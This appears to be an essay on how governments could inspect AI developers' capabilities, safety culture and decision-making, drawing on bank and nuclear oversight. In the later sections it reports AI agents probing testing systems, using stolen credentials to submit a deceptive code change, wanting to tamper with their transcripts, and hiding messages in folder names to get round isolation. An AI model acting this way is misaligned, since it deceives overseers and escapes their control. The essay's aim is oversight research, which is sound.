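Even a test that no model could saturate, cheat or recognize would cover only the abilities its designers had thought of. On December 2, 2026, three American cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had told them of recent discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the offices saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the same day, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to new encryption faster. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had shared its research with the government.

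A government form would very likely have included a hacking test, because officials have worried about AI and hacking for years. But a test built from known flaws can't show that a model can weaken an encryption method that experts consider safe. The regulator could have asked models to attack such methods, and success would have been easy to check, but somebody would have had to think of that test first. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws the general lesson that AI will gain abilities people had not considered in advance, and that some of these will seem obvious in hindsight.

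The form could include an open question, such as "What has your latest model done that you did not expect?" This would be worth adding because voluntary disclosure worked in this case. But the company would decide what counted as unexpected, and a busy employee could write "nothing significant" every quarter.

### How an inspector looks for surprises

An inspector can start with the logs of tests that the company has already run. By reading logs, UK AISI found cheating that the scores would not have revealed. In one case, UK AISI had accidentally made a hacking test impossible to solve, and the failing score on a form would have suggested a weak model. The log showed that the model had run code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's own testing systems. The attempt did no damage, but it revealed far more about the model than solving the intended task would have.

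An inspector can also ask researchers what has surprised them, such as a result they reran because they didn't believe it. They may describe something that never reached a report because it was nobody's job to test it. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. This understates the value of documents, since the log of the impossible test was one. But an inspector who doesn't know what she is looking for would struggle to find it in a million files, and an engineer may be able to point her to the right one.

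Finally, she can give the model tasks that are not on any list. If the model scores well on separate tests of chemistry and of controlling laboratory equipment, for example, she might ask it to plan and run a whole experiment. If the company's staff have noticed that it is oddly good at imitating colleagues' writing, she might test whether it can persuade an employee to approve a request.

Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it isn't aware of being observed, which would get around evaluation awareness. Steinhardt objects that reading a random sample of real interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. These points are compatible because samples of real use can show whether a model behaves as well outside tests as in them, but they won't reveal an ability that no user has yet tried to draw out.

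Open-ended inspection is expensive and never finished, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove there was nothing to find, just as a failed test attack doesn't prove that a company is secure. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which few agencies could afford. The results can also be hard to interpret and to share. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had a high level of access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A government supervisor might be able to read the redacted parts but would still have to interpret them.

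### Measuring ability in human time

Test designers have looked for measures that keep working as models improve. The best known is METR's time horizon. Instead of asking what share of tasks a model solves, METR asks how long the tasks take people. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model make six attempts at each task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. In a simple form, the curve is

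chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For a model with a horizon of four hours and k = 1, the chance is 80 percent on one-hour tasks and 20 percent on sixteen-hour tasks.

The four hours in a four-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The result also doesn't show that a model can do half of an employee's four-hour tasks, because METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR also compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project.

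In March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software tasks, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested, and they were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

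That report's title also says these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the best models soon ran out of tasks they were likely to fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had required extra safeguards above 24 hours, nobody could have said whether this model needed them. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable.

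When so few tasks are hard enough, small choices in the analysis also matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older ones. A company just above a legal threshold would have good reason to dispute such details.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 27 hours could become anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

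Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for a model either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A regulator can reasonably use time horizons to track how fast the whole industry is moving, but they are a poor basis for a rule that applies to one model and not to a slightly weaker one.

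### Can an index or a schedule of new tests keep the form alive?

The Epoch Capabilities Index handles saturation by combining many tests into one scale. Results from models that have taken both an older test and a newer, harder one show how the two relate, so the scale can continue after models score near the maximum on the older test. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. METR used the index in its assessment at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the result as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That comparison required a combined scale because no single fixed test would have stayed useful for long enough.

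An index is much worse at detecting a particular danger. In a simple average of ten tests, a model that jumped from 20 to 80 percent on the only biology test and stayed the same on the others would gain just six points, which might look like ordinary progress. The Epoch index combines scores differently, but it could also hide such a jump, so a regulator should collect the results of each test as well.

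It is also unclear how much ability a point on a test represents. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. Scores can usually put models in the right order, but *General capability* explains that a small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the opposite. So the record score is decent evidence that Fable 5.2 is better than GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters for safety.

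An index also misses whatever its tests miss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers, and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from the organization's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

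Naam (2026) makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared time horizons inferred from index scores with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are a good reason not to use an index score to claim what a model can do at work. They don't prove that the index ranks models wrongly, because success inside a company depends heavily on which tasks the staff hand over.

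The other option is to replace the tests on a schedule. A regulator could keep the new tasks secret until each round, which would make them harder to train on, and reuse some old ones so that results could be compared across rounds. This would help a great deal with saturation, but it becomes more expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

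At METR's rate of improvement, a 27-hour horizon would pass 32 hours within a month. If horizons kept growing tenfold a year, an equivalent set a year later would need 320-hour tasks, 32,000 hours of human work, and more than $10 million at the same hourly cost. Each attempt would take a person eight weeks of full-time work, during which the models' horizons would grow by about another 40 percent. Governments could afford this, at least for a year or two, but the delay is harder to avoid. They could save time by asking experts to estimate how long the tasks would take, but the results would be less reliable.

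Someone also has to think of the new tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

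## Can safety culture and the quality of decisions be measured?

Once a regulator knows what a model can do, it needs to know how the company will respond. The response depends partly on the company's safety culture, meaning how its people treat safety when it conflicts with other goals, and partly on how well its leaders weigh the evidence.

Written policies are a poor guide to safety culture or the quality of decisions. In *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), describes a bank it examined where risk management was high on the agenda. But senior managers gave their attention only to commercial successes, never to business that staff had blocked because it was too risky. Employees concluded that commercial success mattered more than managing risk, while an official who read only the bank's policies would have concluded the opposite.

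Results are also a poor guide to the quality of a decision, because a company that hardly tests a model before releasing it may avoid harm by luck, and one that tests thoroughly may still miss a flaw. To judge the decision, an official needs to know what the people in charge knew at the time and how they used that information.

Regulators in other industries have found ways to assess at least some aspects of safety culture and the quality of decisions. American nuclear regulators have counted signs of a poor safety culture, Australian bank regulators have surveyed employees, and Dutch regulators have sent psychologists to observe boards at work.

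### Counting clues at nuclear plants

The NRC recognized in 1989 that safety culture mattered, but left it to the plants' owners because it thought evaluating culture directly would mean doing management's job. After the hole at Davis-Besse, the NRC's commissioners told the staff in 2004 to address safety culture more fully, and new procedures took effect in July 2006.

Under these procedures, whenever inspectors find a problem that is more than minor, they ask which habits contributed to it, but they don't normally rate the plant's culture. GAO gives the example of a valve that didn't work properly because employees had not followed the correct maintenance procedure. Inspectors put this under "human performance", one of three areas. The other two are how well the plant finds and fixes its own problems, and whether staff feel free to raise concerns.

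Several skipped procedures in a year suggest a habit rather than an accident. Every six months, the NRC looked for such patterns in the past year's findings. If more than three findings had similar causes and the NRC doubted that the plant was dealing with them, it formally declared an issue. If the same issue came up in three assessments in a row, the NRC could ask the owner to evaluate the plant's safety culture.

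These patterns predict trouble. The NRC staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) cites a review of plants with enough similar findings to count as a pattern. Within the next year, these plants were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of the best oversight category and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have led to a serious accident.

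Doubling a small risk still leaves it fairly small, though. If 10 percent of ordinary plants got worse in a year and 20 percent of flagged plants did, four out of five flagged plants would be false alarms. That accuracy is good enough for deciding where to send inspectors, but not for punishing anyone. A plant with many problems also reaches the threshold more easily, so the pattern may partly measure its total number of problems, whatever their cause.

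The method is weakest at detecting whether staff feel free to raise concerns, which is the part of culture that is hardest to see. Of 1,890 findings that GAO counted between 2001 and 2005, inspectors linked only five to this problem. Inspectors can trace a failed valve to a skipped procedure much more easily than to an engineer who was afraid to speak.

The results also depend heavily on where the NRC sets the threshold. In 2015 it raised the threshold from four findings with the same detailed cause to six. Plants reached the new threshold six times in the following decade, but the old one would have flagged 89 cases. Half of those 89 lasted for only one assessment, and the NRC's staff conclude that plants usually correct themselves without the agency's help. Some inspectors conclude that the threshold is too high, and the figures are consistent with both views.

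Inspectors had to choose among 23 detailed causes, and many events had more than one. The NRC's staff admit that the choice was sometimes subjective, and that inspectors and owners put more effort into making it as a plant approached the threshold. The owner of a plant with five findings under one cause has good reason to argue that the sixth belongs under another.

NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records the commissioners' January decision to replace the 23 causes with the three broad areas. This should reduce the arguments, but plants will learn less about what to fix. The commissioners asked the staff to reconsider the thresholds or find another objective way to identify a pattern. The agency has also changed how it evaluates problems that are more than minor, and American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* reports that the agency expects fewer findings of very low significance.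 These make up nearly all findings, so inspectors will have fewer to count when looking for a pattern.

An AI regulator could copy the method by recording a cause for every incident, late test and gap in monitoring, but it would need many findings. Between 2001 and 2005, inspectors made about eight findings per plant each year, even though they were on site almost continuously. A developer with eight findings a year would rarely have six with the same detailed cause, so broad categories would work better for AI, at least at first.

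### Surveying the staff

APRA, the Australian bank regulator, surveys employees about risk culture, which it defines as the norms and practices that shape how well an organization can identify, discuss, escalate and act on its risks. APRA's *Transforming risk culture* describes a 2021 trial at ten insurers with about 11,600 employees. Each employee rated their agreement with about 40 statements. APRA's list of questions for a later version for banks includes the statement that leaders "appropriately challenge decisions to ensure good risk management".

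The statements cover ten aspects of risk culture. For each one, APRA calculates the share of employees who agree or strongly agree, and compares the companies. The survey is very close to a standard form, except that employees fill it in instead of the company.

In the trial, 20 percent of respondents failed an attention-check question, and APRA discarded their answers. The failure rate fell to 6 to 7 percent in the next survey, which went to about 165,500 employees at 18 banks. APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture* reports that three quarters of executives thought their bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management. Legal, risk and compliance staff were far less positive. Executives were also eight percentage points more positive than ordinary employees about whether people felt safe to speak up.

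For most banks, the low scores were in areas where APRA's supervisors had already found weaknesses. This suggests the survey detects real weaknesses. It also means that APRA learned less from the survey than a new AI regulator would, since the new regulator would have no supervisory history to draw on.

The survey still has serious limits, because only 42 percent of employees at the five largest banks responded. If 80 percent of respondents at a bank with that response rate agreed with a statement, the true share among all its employees could be anywhere from 34 to 92 percent, depending on the views of those who didn't respond. The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, but employees who distrust management may be especially reluctant to answer.

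Employees could also give flattering answers if a low score would hurt the company, and many people at AI companies own shares in their employer. The gap between executives' scores and safety staff's scores is therefore more useful than the overall score, because it stays the same if everyone exaggerates by the same amount. To measure the gap, a regulator has to report the safety team's answers separately, and a manager could easily guess who in a team of eight had complained. The regulator might have to keep these figures from the company.

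APRA says it can't determine a company's risk culture from the survey alone. It compares the answers with reports of rule breaches, other data and what its supervisors learn from dealing with the company.

### Psychologists in the boardroom

The Dutch approach relies far more on the inspector. DNB writes in *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* that after the 2008 financial crisis it decided supervision based on figures and facts "no longer sufficed". It hired four organizational psychologists, two specialists in managing change and two lawyers with banking experience.

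*Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes how DNB conducts an examination. The team picks one important decision, such as buying another company or launching a new product. Board members assess themselves in a survey, and the team then interviews them one by one about how they made the decision, how the chief executive behaved and how freely people disagreed. The team also watches a board meeting. Because one meeting proves little, DNB uses the visit to test conclusions it has begun to form. Surveys of employees at all levels show whether the rest of the company sees its leaders in the same way.

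Supervisors from another agency and colleagues who took no part in the examination then challenge the team's conclusions. Finally, the team confronts the board with its findings. This conversation can be painful, because one aim is to change how the board behaves.

By 2015, DNB had carried out 54 of these examinations at banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices. It found dominant chief executives with docile boards, senior managers who blocked dissent, and decisions made informally before the official meeting. A survey of written procedures would not have found these informal decisions, because the official meeting still took place.

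DNB's 2023 report on 19 banks found that most had deliberately tried to improve how they made decisions, for example by recording the opinions of risk staff. But at about half of them, boards still consulted risk staff and non-executive directors too late and left too little time for debate. DNB also found that critical discussion was even scarcer at banks that thought highly of their own risk culture. So a regulator should perhaps be a little more suspicious of an AI developer that describes its own culture as excellent on a form.

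DNB mostly examined banks it was already worried about, so these figures don't describe banks in general. DNB also reports improvements at banks it visited repeatedly, but those banks might have improved anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the examinations help.

Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including DNB staff, bankers and consultants. They found a generally positive response to the program, but its tangible effect "remains unproven". They also doubted that it would work as well in larger banking systems with a different business culture. They interviewed everyone who agreed to talk, so the sample may have left out the program's harshest critics.

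Some of the bankers thought DNB paid too much attention to the board and the chief executive. One called superficial changes in executives' behavior the "worst outcome of the oversight", and another warned that people without the right skills could badly misjudge a company. Conley and colleagues also ask whether the psychologists see real behavior or a performance. A chief executive can invite objections while an inspector is in the room, but keeping up the act is harder through a dozen separate interviews about a decision the board made last year, especially if the inspector also reads the emails.

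### Grading AI companies' documents

Nobody has yet published a DNB-style examination of an AI company. Outsiders have mostly rated what companies write about themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' safety frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management. The 65 criteria came from standards in AI and other high-risk industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent.

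One criterion is whether the company has an executive risk officer, a senior person specifically responsible for risk who could challenge other managers. Anthropic scored 75 percent because its framework describes a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role. The median was 0 percent, so a typical framework doesn't clearly assign this job to anyone.

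A score of 0 percent here is useful because if a framework names nobody, an outsider can't hold anyone responsible for failing to object. But the score reflects only what the document says. A company could score well by appointing a risk officer and describing the post in detail, yet never invite her to a meeting about a release. Another company with no such post would score lower, even if its chief executive had twice delayed a model because a junior researcher was worried.

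Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and they list among their limitations that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. Their scores also involve some subjective judgment, but they publish the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so readers can check the scores more easily than they could check most inspectors' judgments.

The ratings show most clearly how much companies have left open. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, but don't specify who makes the final decision or who can veto it. This wording gives an inspector almost nothing to hold the company to. It may also be prudent for the company, since California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and a framework that promises less is harder to violate.

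Governance is also where companies could improve most easily. A company that copied the best practice found in any framework on each governance criterion would score 75 percent, while the median is 20 percent. Most of that improvement would require new commitments rather than new science. A regulator could use a form to ask for many of these commitments, including who can stop a release and whom that person reports to.

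The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, asks outside experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The index covers more than frameworks, with 33 indicators in six domains according to Stelling and colleagues. This breadth makes it harder for a company to do well with one polished document. But the experts still work mainly from public information and companies' own answers, so they are no better placed than SaferAI to tell whether managers listen to the safety team.

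### Auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors could assess a company's safety culture and the quality of its decisions. They check whether its rules and controls work, and report directly to the board instead of to the managers they are checking. Most large companies in other industries have them. Yet seven of the 12 AI safety frameworks that SaferAI rated scored 0 percent for involving internal audit.

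*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that internal auditors examine models, the systems around them, and governance. Governance audits would cover safety committees, the checks a model must pass before release, how staff pass warnings upward, and when managers can override a check. Auditors would read incident records and interview staff as well as reading policies. For example, an auditor could pick five releases, find everyone who raised a concern about them, and ask each person what happened next.

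Gomez and colleagues expect audits of governance to cost less and stay accurate for longer than audits of models, because committees and reporting lines change more slowly than models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that outside auditing combine occasional deep assessments of governance and safety culture with continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a system's settings. The auditors would also see governance records and interview staff.

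That seems right for formal structures, but culture can change faster. If a company loses its head of safety, or a competitor releases a much better model, staff may start treating warnings differently within weeks. A regulator should bring the next assessment forward after an event like that.

The main weakness of internal auditors is that the company pays them. Reporting to the board helps only if the board is independent of the chief executive. Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at DNB, told Starling Insights that employees may be less likely to speak up when a dominant shareholder is also the chief executive. A form can record who controls the company's votes and who can dismiss the head of audit. This would show how vulnerable the auditors are to pressure, but not whether they would report problems despite it.

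An outside regulator could read the internal auditors' reports and then check a few of the cases itself, much as the Federal Reserve does with a bank's own risk reviews.

### The update that felt slightly off

OpenAI has described one of its own decisions in unusual detail. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

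*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what OpenAI knew before it released a model update. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured it.

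OpenAI trusted the good figures over vague misgivings and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A quarterly form that collected test results would have recorded a successful release. The figures were accurate but measured the wrong things. User approval, for example, was weak evidence against this danger, because users may like a model for flattering them. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, which it believes helped cause the problem.

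It is less clear that the decision was bad given what OpenAI knew at the time. Testers presumably find something slightly odd about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and a company that stopped for every such remark would rarely release anything. OpenAI's account omits how many testers objected, how often similar warnings had been right before, and who made the final decision. Without these facts, an outsider can't judge how careless the decision was, even though it turned out badly.

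### What should a decision record contain?

An inspector could judge the GPT-4o update much better if OpenAI had written down the missing facts at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record of the evidence, the challenges and the name of the person who decided, which is a good start. Judging by this case, the record should also include the alternatives the company considered and the risks it had not tested.

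| Record | What could go on a form | What an inspector must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | Each option, such as release, delay or a smaller trial, and the date someone proposed it | Whether anyone took the alternatives seriously |
| Evidence | Tests run, their results, and known risks without a test | Whether the tests addressed what people were worried about |
| Dissent | Number of reviewers, number who objected, and when | Whether the people in charge understood the objections and answered them |
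| Who decided | Name, position, time, and who else could have stopped the release | Whether that person was really free to say no |
| What happened next | Problems found, date of any withdrawal, changes to the process | Whether the changes address the cause |

The middle column, "known risks without a test", would have helped in April 2025. OpenAI would have had to list sycophancy there, since its staff had discussed it. An official who saw that entry next to an objection from the testers would have had a specific reason to ask questions. The company might also have noticed the problem itself while filling in the form.

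These fields would become more useful as records accumulated. For example, a company's testers might have been uneasy about ten of its 40 updates. If four of those ten later caused trouble, compared with one of the other 30, the rate of trouble would be 40 percent when testers were uneasy and about 3 percent when they were not. The person in charge would then know how seriously to take a tester's unease about the next update. A regulator could also see whether the company was ignoring a warning sign that had proved reliable.

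This works only if testers record their unease before anyone knows the result. It also becomes harder once the company acts on the warnings, because it will never learn whether an update it held back would have caused trouble. And testers may stop mentioning vague feelings if each one is permanently recorded under their name. The form should therefore give only the number of objections, and the company should keep the names in its files for an inspector.

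An inspector usually knows how a decision turned out, which can bias her judgment of it. A decision that led to an embarrassing withdrawal looks reckless in hindsight, while an equally careless one that did no harm looks fine. To reduce this bias, she could read the record up to the moment of decision and write down her opinion before reading what happened next. She should also review some decisions that turned out well and some in which the company held a model back.

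An inspector would still need to talk to people. A record might show that three testers objected and that the head of the product team replied within an hour. The testers could tell her whether the reply changed anything, or whether everyone already knew that the release date was fixed. OpenAI has said that it would block releases over concerns about a model's behavior even when the figures looked good. A standard form could record how many releases it has blocked for this reason since then. But if the number is zero, someone would have to read the objections to tell whether any of them should have stopped a release.

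### Bias and interference

Many companies would object to an inspector judging their culture, and they would have some good arguments. When the NRC added safety culture to its oversight, people in the industry complained that the concept was too intangible to measure and would make inspections subjective. Plant managers told GAO that they did not always understand why inspectors had linked a finding to culture, or how to clear themselves. Bank examiners' reliance on their opinion of management is a major source of disagreement among them, which suggests that the worry about subjectivity is justified.

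An inspector may also mistake an unfamiliar working style for a bad culture. For example, researchers at one company might argue loudly in meetings, while those at another hardly speak but write long comments on a shared document. An inspector who only watched the meetings might conclude that nobody at the second company dared to disagree.

More specific questions would help. An inspector can ask what the last three objections to a release were, who answered them and what changed, instead of asking whether the company welcomes dissent. Researchers at both companies could answer these questions, whatever their meetings are like. Two inspectors are also more likely to agree on whether anyone answered an objection than on whether a company is "open".

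Using several assessors reduces individual bias more than shared bias. Suppose one inspector's rating is typically off by 0.6 of a grade. If the errors of four inspectors are unrelated, their average will typically be off by 0.3. But if half of the variance in their errors comes from something they share, such as the same training or a common liking for confident managers, the average will still be off by about 0.47. DNB's practice of having outsiders, including people from another agency, challenge the conclusions is therefore better than sending a larger team. The inspectors should also write down their ratings before discussing them, so that the most senior one doesn't decide for everyone.

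Interference is harder to avoid, because an inspector who points out that a chief executive dominates the board wants something to change. DNB tries to limit this by not prescribing what a good culture looks like. It usually describes what it saw and leaves the remedy to the board, and gives orders only when the risks are serious and the board doesn't recognize them. But a consultant told Conley and colleagues that DNB clearly has opinions about culture and pressures companies to follow them, though no law forbids a dominant chief executive.

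Putting the basic duties in law could reduce this problem for an AI regulator. For example, a statute could require a developer to record objections before a release, answer them, and let a named person outside the product team delay the release. The regulator could then enforce these duties without deciding whether the model should be released or what the tone of the company's meetings should be.

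Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, would go further and keep government officials out of developers' offices. He wants independent evaluators to sit in those offices and in the company's chat channels, because many of the worst risks come from how the company makes its decisions. He thinks this is too intrusive for the government to do itself, and he doubts that government inspectors would learn much, since staff might stop posting in a channel once inspectors joined it. Independent evaluators would have a better relationship with the staff, although he concedes that this could make them too friendly.

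His proposal would put some distance between officials and the company, but the government would still have influence because the evaluators would report to it. Employees who know this might be almost as careful around the evaluators as around officials. The evaluators would have to agree in advance on what they would pass on, and the staff would have to believe them.

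## What moves an indicator from the form to the inspector, or back?

Until the 1980s, American bank regulators used minimum capital ratios only as guidelines. If a bank fell below the minimum, an examiner took a closer look and decided whether anything had to change. The first binding rule came in 1985 and was very simple. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former governor of the Federal Reserve, describes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* how the rules then became so detailed that they largely replaced examiners' judgment about how much risk a bank could take.

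Regulators could set a numerical requirement for banks in 1985 partly because they had already examined banks for more than a century. Tarullo thinks it may be sensible for them to gain experience with a new product before setting numerical requirements for it. An AI inspector might likewise begin by asking each developer how it handles warnings about its agents. After a dozen conversations, she may find that the most useful thing to know is how many warnings a developer discards before a person sees them. The regulator can then add that number to the form, and she can use her next visit to examine something else.

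### Records that companies already keep

Reporting also gets easier when companies start recording an activity for their own reasons. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) asserts that most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help automate their work. They also log the experiments and jobs that staff run. A regulator may therefore be able to use these records instead of a survey to learn how researchers spend their time.

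But companies design these records for their own purposes. The transcripts that investigators received after the Hugging Face break-in showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct that information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the team estimated the action times and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. If a regulator wanted to know how quickly companies stop misbehaving agents, it would first have to require a time stamp on every action.

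### Can AI read the rest?

Messages and written reasoning used to need a human reader, but AI tools can now sort them into categories and count them. At OpenAI, METR's team used GPT-5.6 Sol to do this for the agents' messages and transcripts.

The results depended heavily on the definitions. One search found that at least 20 percent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of cheating the test, put the share at around 50 percent. A regulator would have to settle these definitions before comparing two companies, just as it would for a form that people fill in.

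The AI tools also made mistakes that the team didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified commands found 96 transcripts but missed several others, including the transcript of the agent that started the message board. An agent had also used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the AI tool's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the team asked a second AI tool to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying.

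GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. METR didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have detected a lie. A regulator should therefore use a model from a different developer to read a company's records, and preferably compare the results of two such models.

People could normally check a sample of the AI's work, but many of these transcripts were millions of tokens long. Reading one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would take a person around 50 hours, so checking even 100 transcripts of that length would take 5,000 hours. Short extracts are quicker to read, but the team found them hard to interpret without the surrounding text.

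The investigators thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, so the same work might go better now. On this evidence, though, AI tools are better suited to showing inspectors where to look than to filling in a form. A wrongly flagged transcript wastes some of an inspector's time, but the same error in a form becomes an official figure that perhaps nobody will check.

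Tarullo considers AI the most promising way to improve bank supervision, and he would also begin by using it to direct examiners' attention. The AI would read financial data, confidential findings and banks' own communications, and flag possible problems. Examiners would have to investigate each one and record their conclusions, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. Today an examiner may keep a worry to herself because raising something her superiors dismiss could hurt her career, a risk that doesn't apply to software. Tarullo admits that the proposal is speculative and has a "deus ex machina feel".

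### How a good measure fails

At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank reported equity of $15 billion. Its bonds had lost so much value that, at market prices, its equity would have been minus $3 billion. The rules let all but the largest banks leave such losses out of their regulatory capital until they sold the bonds, so the bank's capital ratios were well above the minimum. After interest rates rose rapidly in 2022, those ratios no longer showed how much loss the bank could absorb, and an examiner had to look at the bonds themselves. AI developers' training compute and fixed test scores are also becoming less informative, because better methods achieve the same capability with less compute and models keep reaching the top scores on existing tests.

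Companies can also learn to satisfy a measure. Tarullo gives the example of credit lines, which let a customer borrow up to a set amount when needed. The original international capital rules required banks to hold capital only for lines longer than a year, and many lines soon lasted just under a year. After the 2008 crisis, regulators required capital for every committed line. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer lines that are "uncommitted" on paper but come with an informal promise to honor them. Banks don't formally report these lines, so regulators need someone inside the bank to spot them.

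An AI developer could do something similar. If a form counted agents that ran unattended for more than 24 hours, the developer could restart each agent after 23 hours and report none. An inspector who looked at the tasks instead of the runs would see that the same work had continued for a week.

Sometimes the activity moves somewhere the form doesn't cover. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in its hacking test from one another, so if a form had asked how many messages they exchanged, the company would probably have answered zero. In fact, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They did this by creating folders in the cache of a service they used to install software and putting the messages in the folders' names, which nobody filling in a form would have thought to count.

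### What changes when AI does more of the research?

People make many decisions without writing them down. A manager may reject an experiment in a hallway conversation, and an inspector will learn about it only if someone tells her. Agents leave far more text. METR's team could see that one agent at OpenAI had given out hundreds of assignments, and that other agents had passed on parts of this work. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to that one agent. The transcripts also included the agents' reasoning, which usually reveals more than a manager's emails would.

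A form could therefore include more facts about how a company does its research, such as who assigned each task and how often a person stepped in. But the amount of text grows much faster than anyone's ability to read it. Suppose 100 researchers each make ten recorded decisions a week, and an inspector reads 200 of the 1,000. If, a few years later, 20 people oversee agents that make 100,000 decisions a week and she still reads 200, her share falls from 20 percent to 0.2 percent. She also has fewer people to question, and each knows less about any particular decision.

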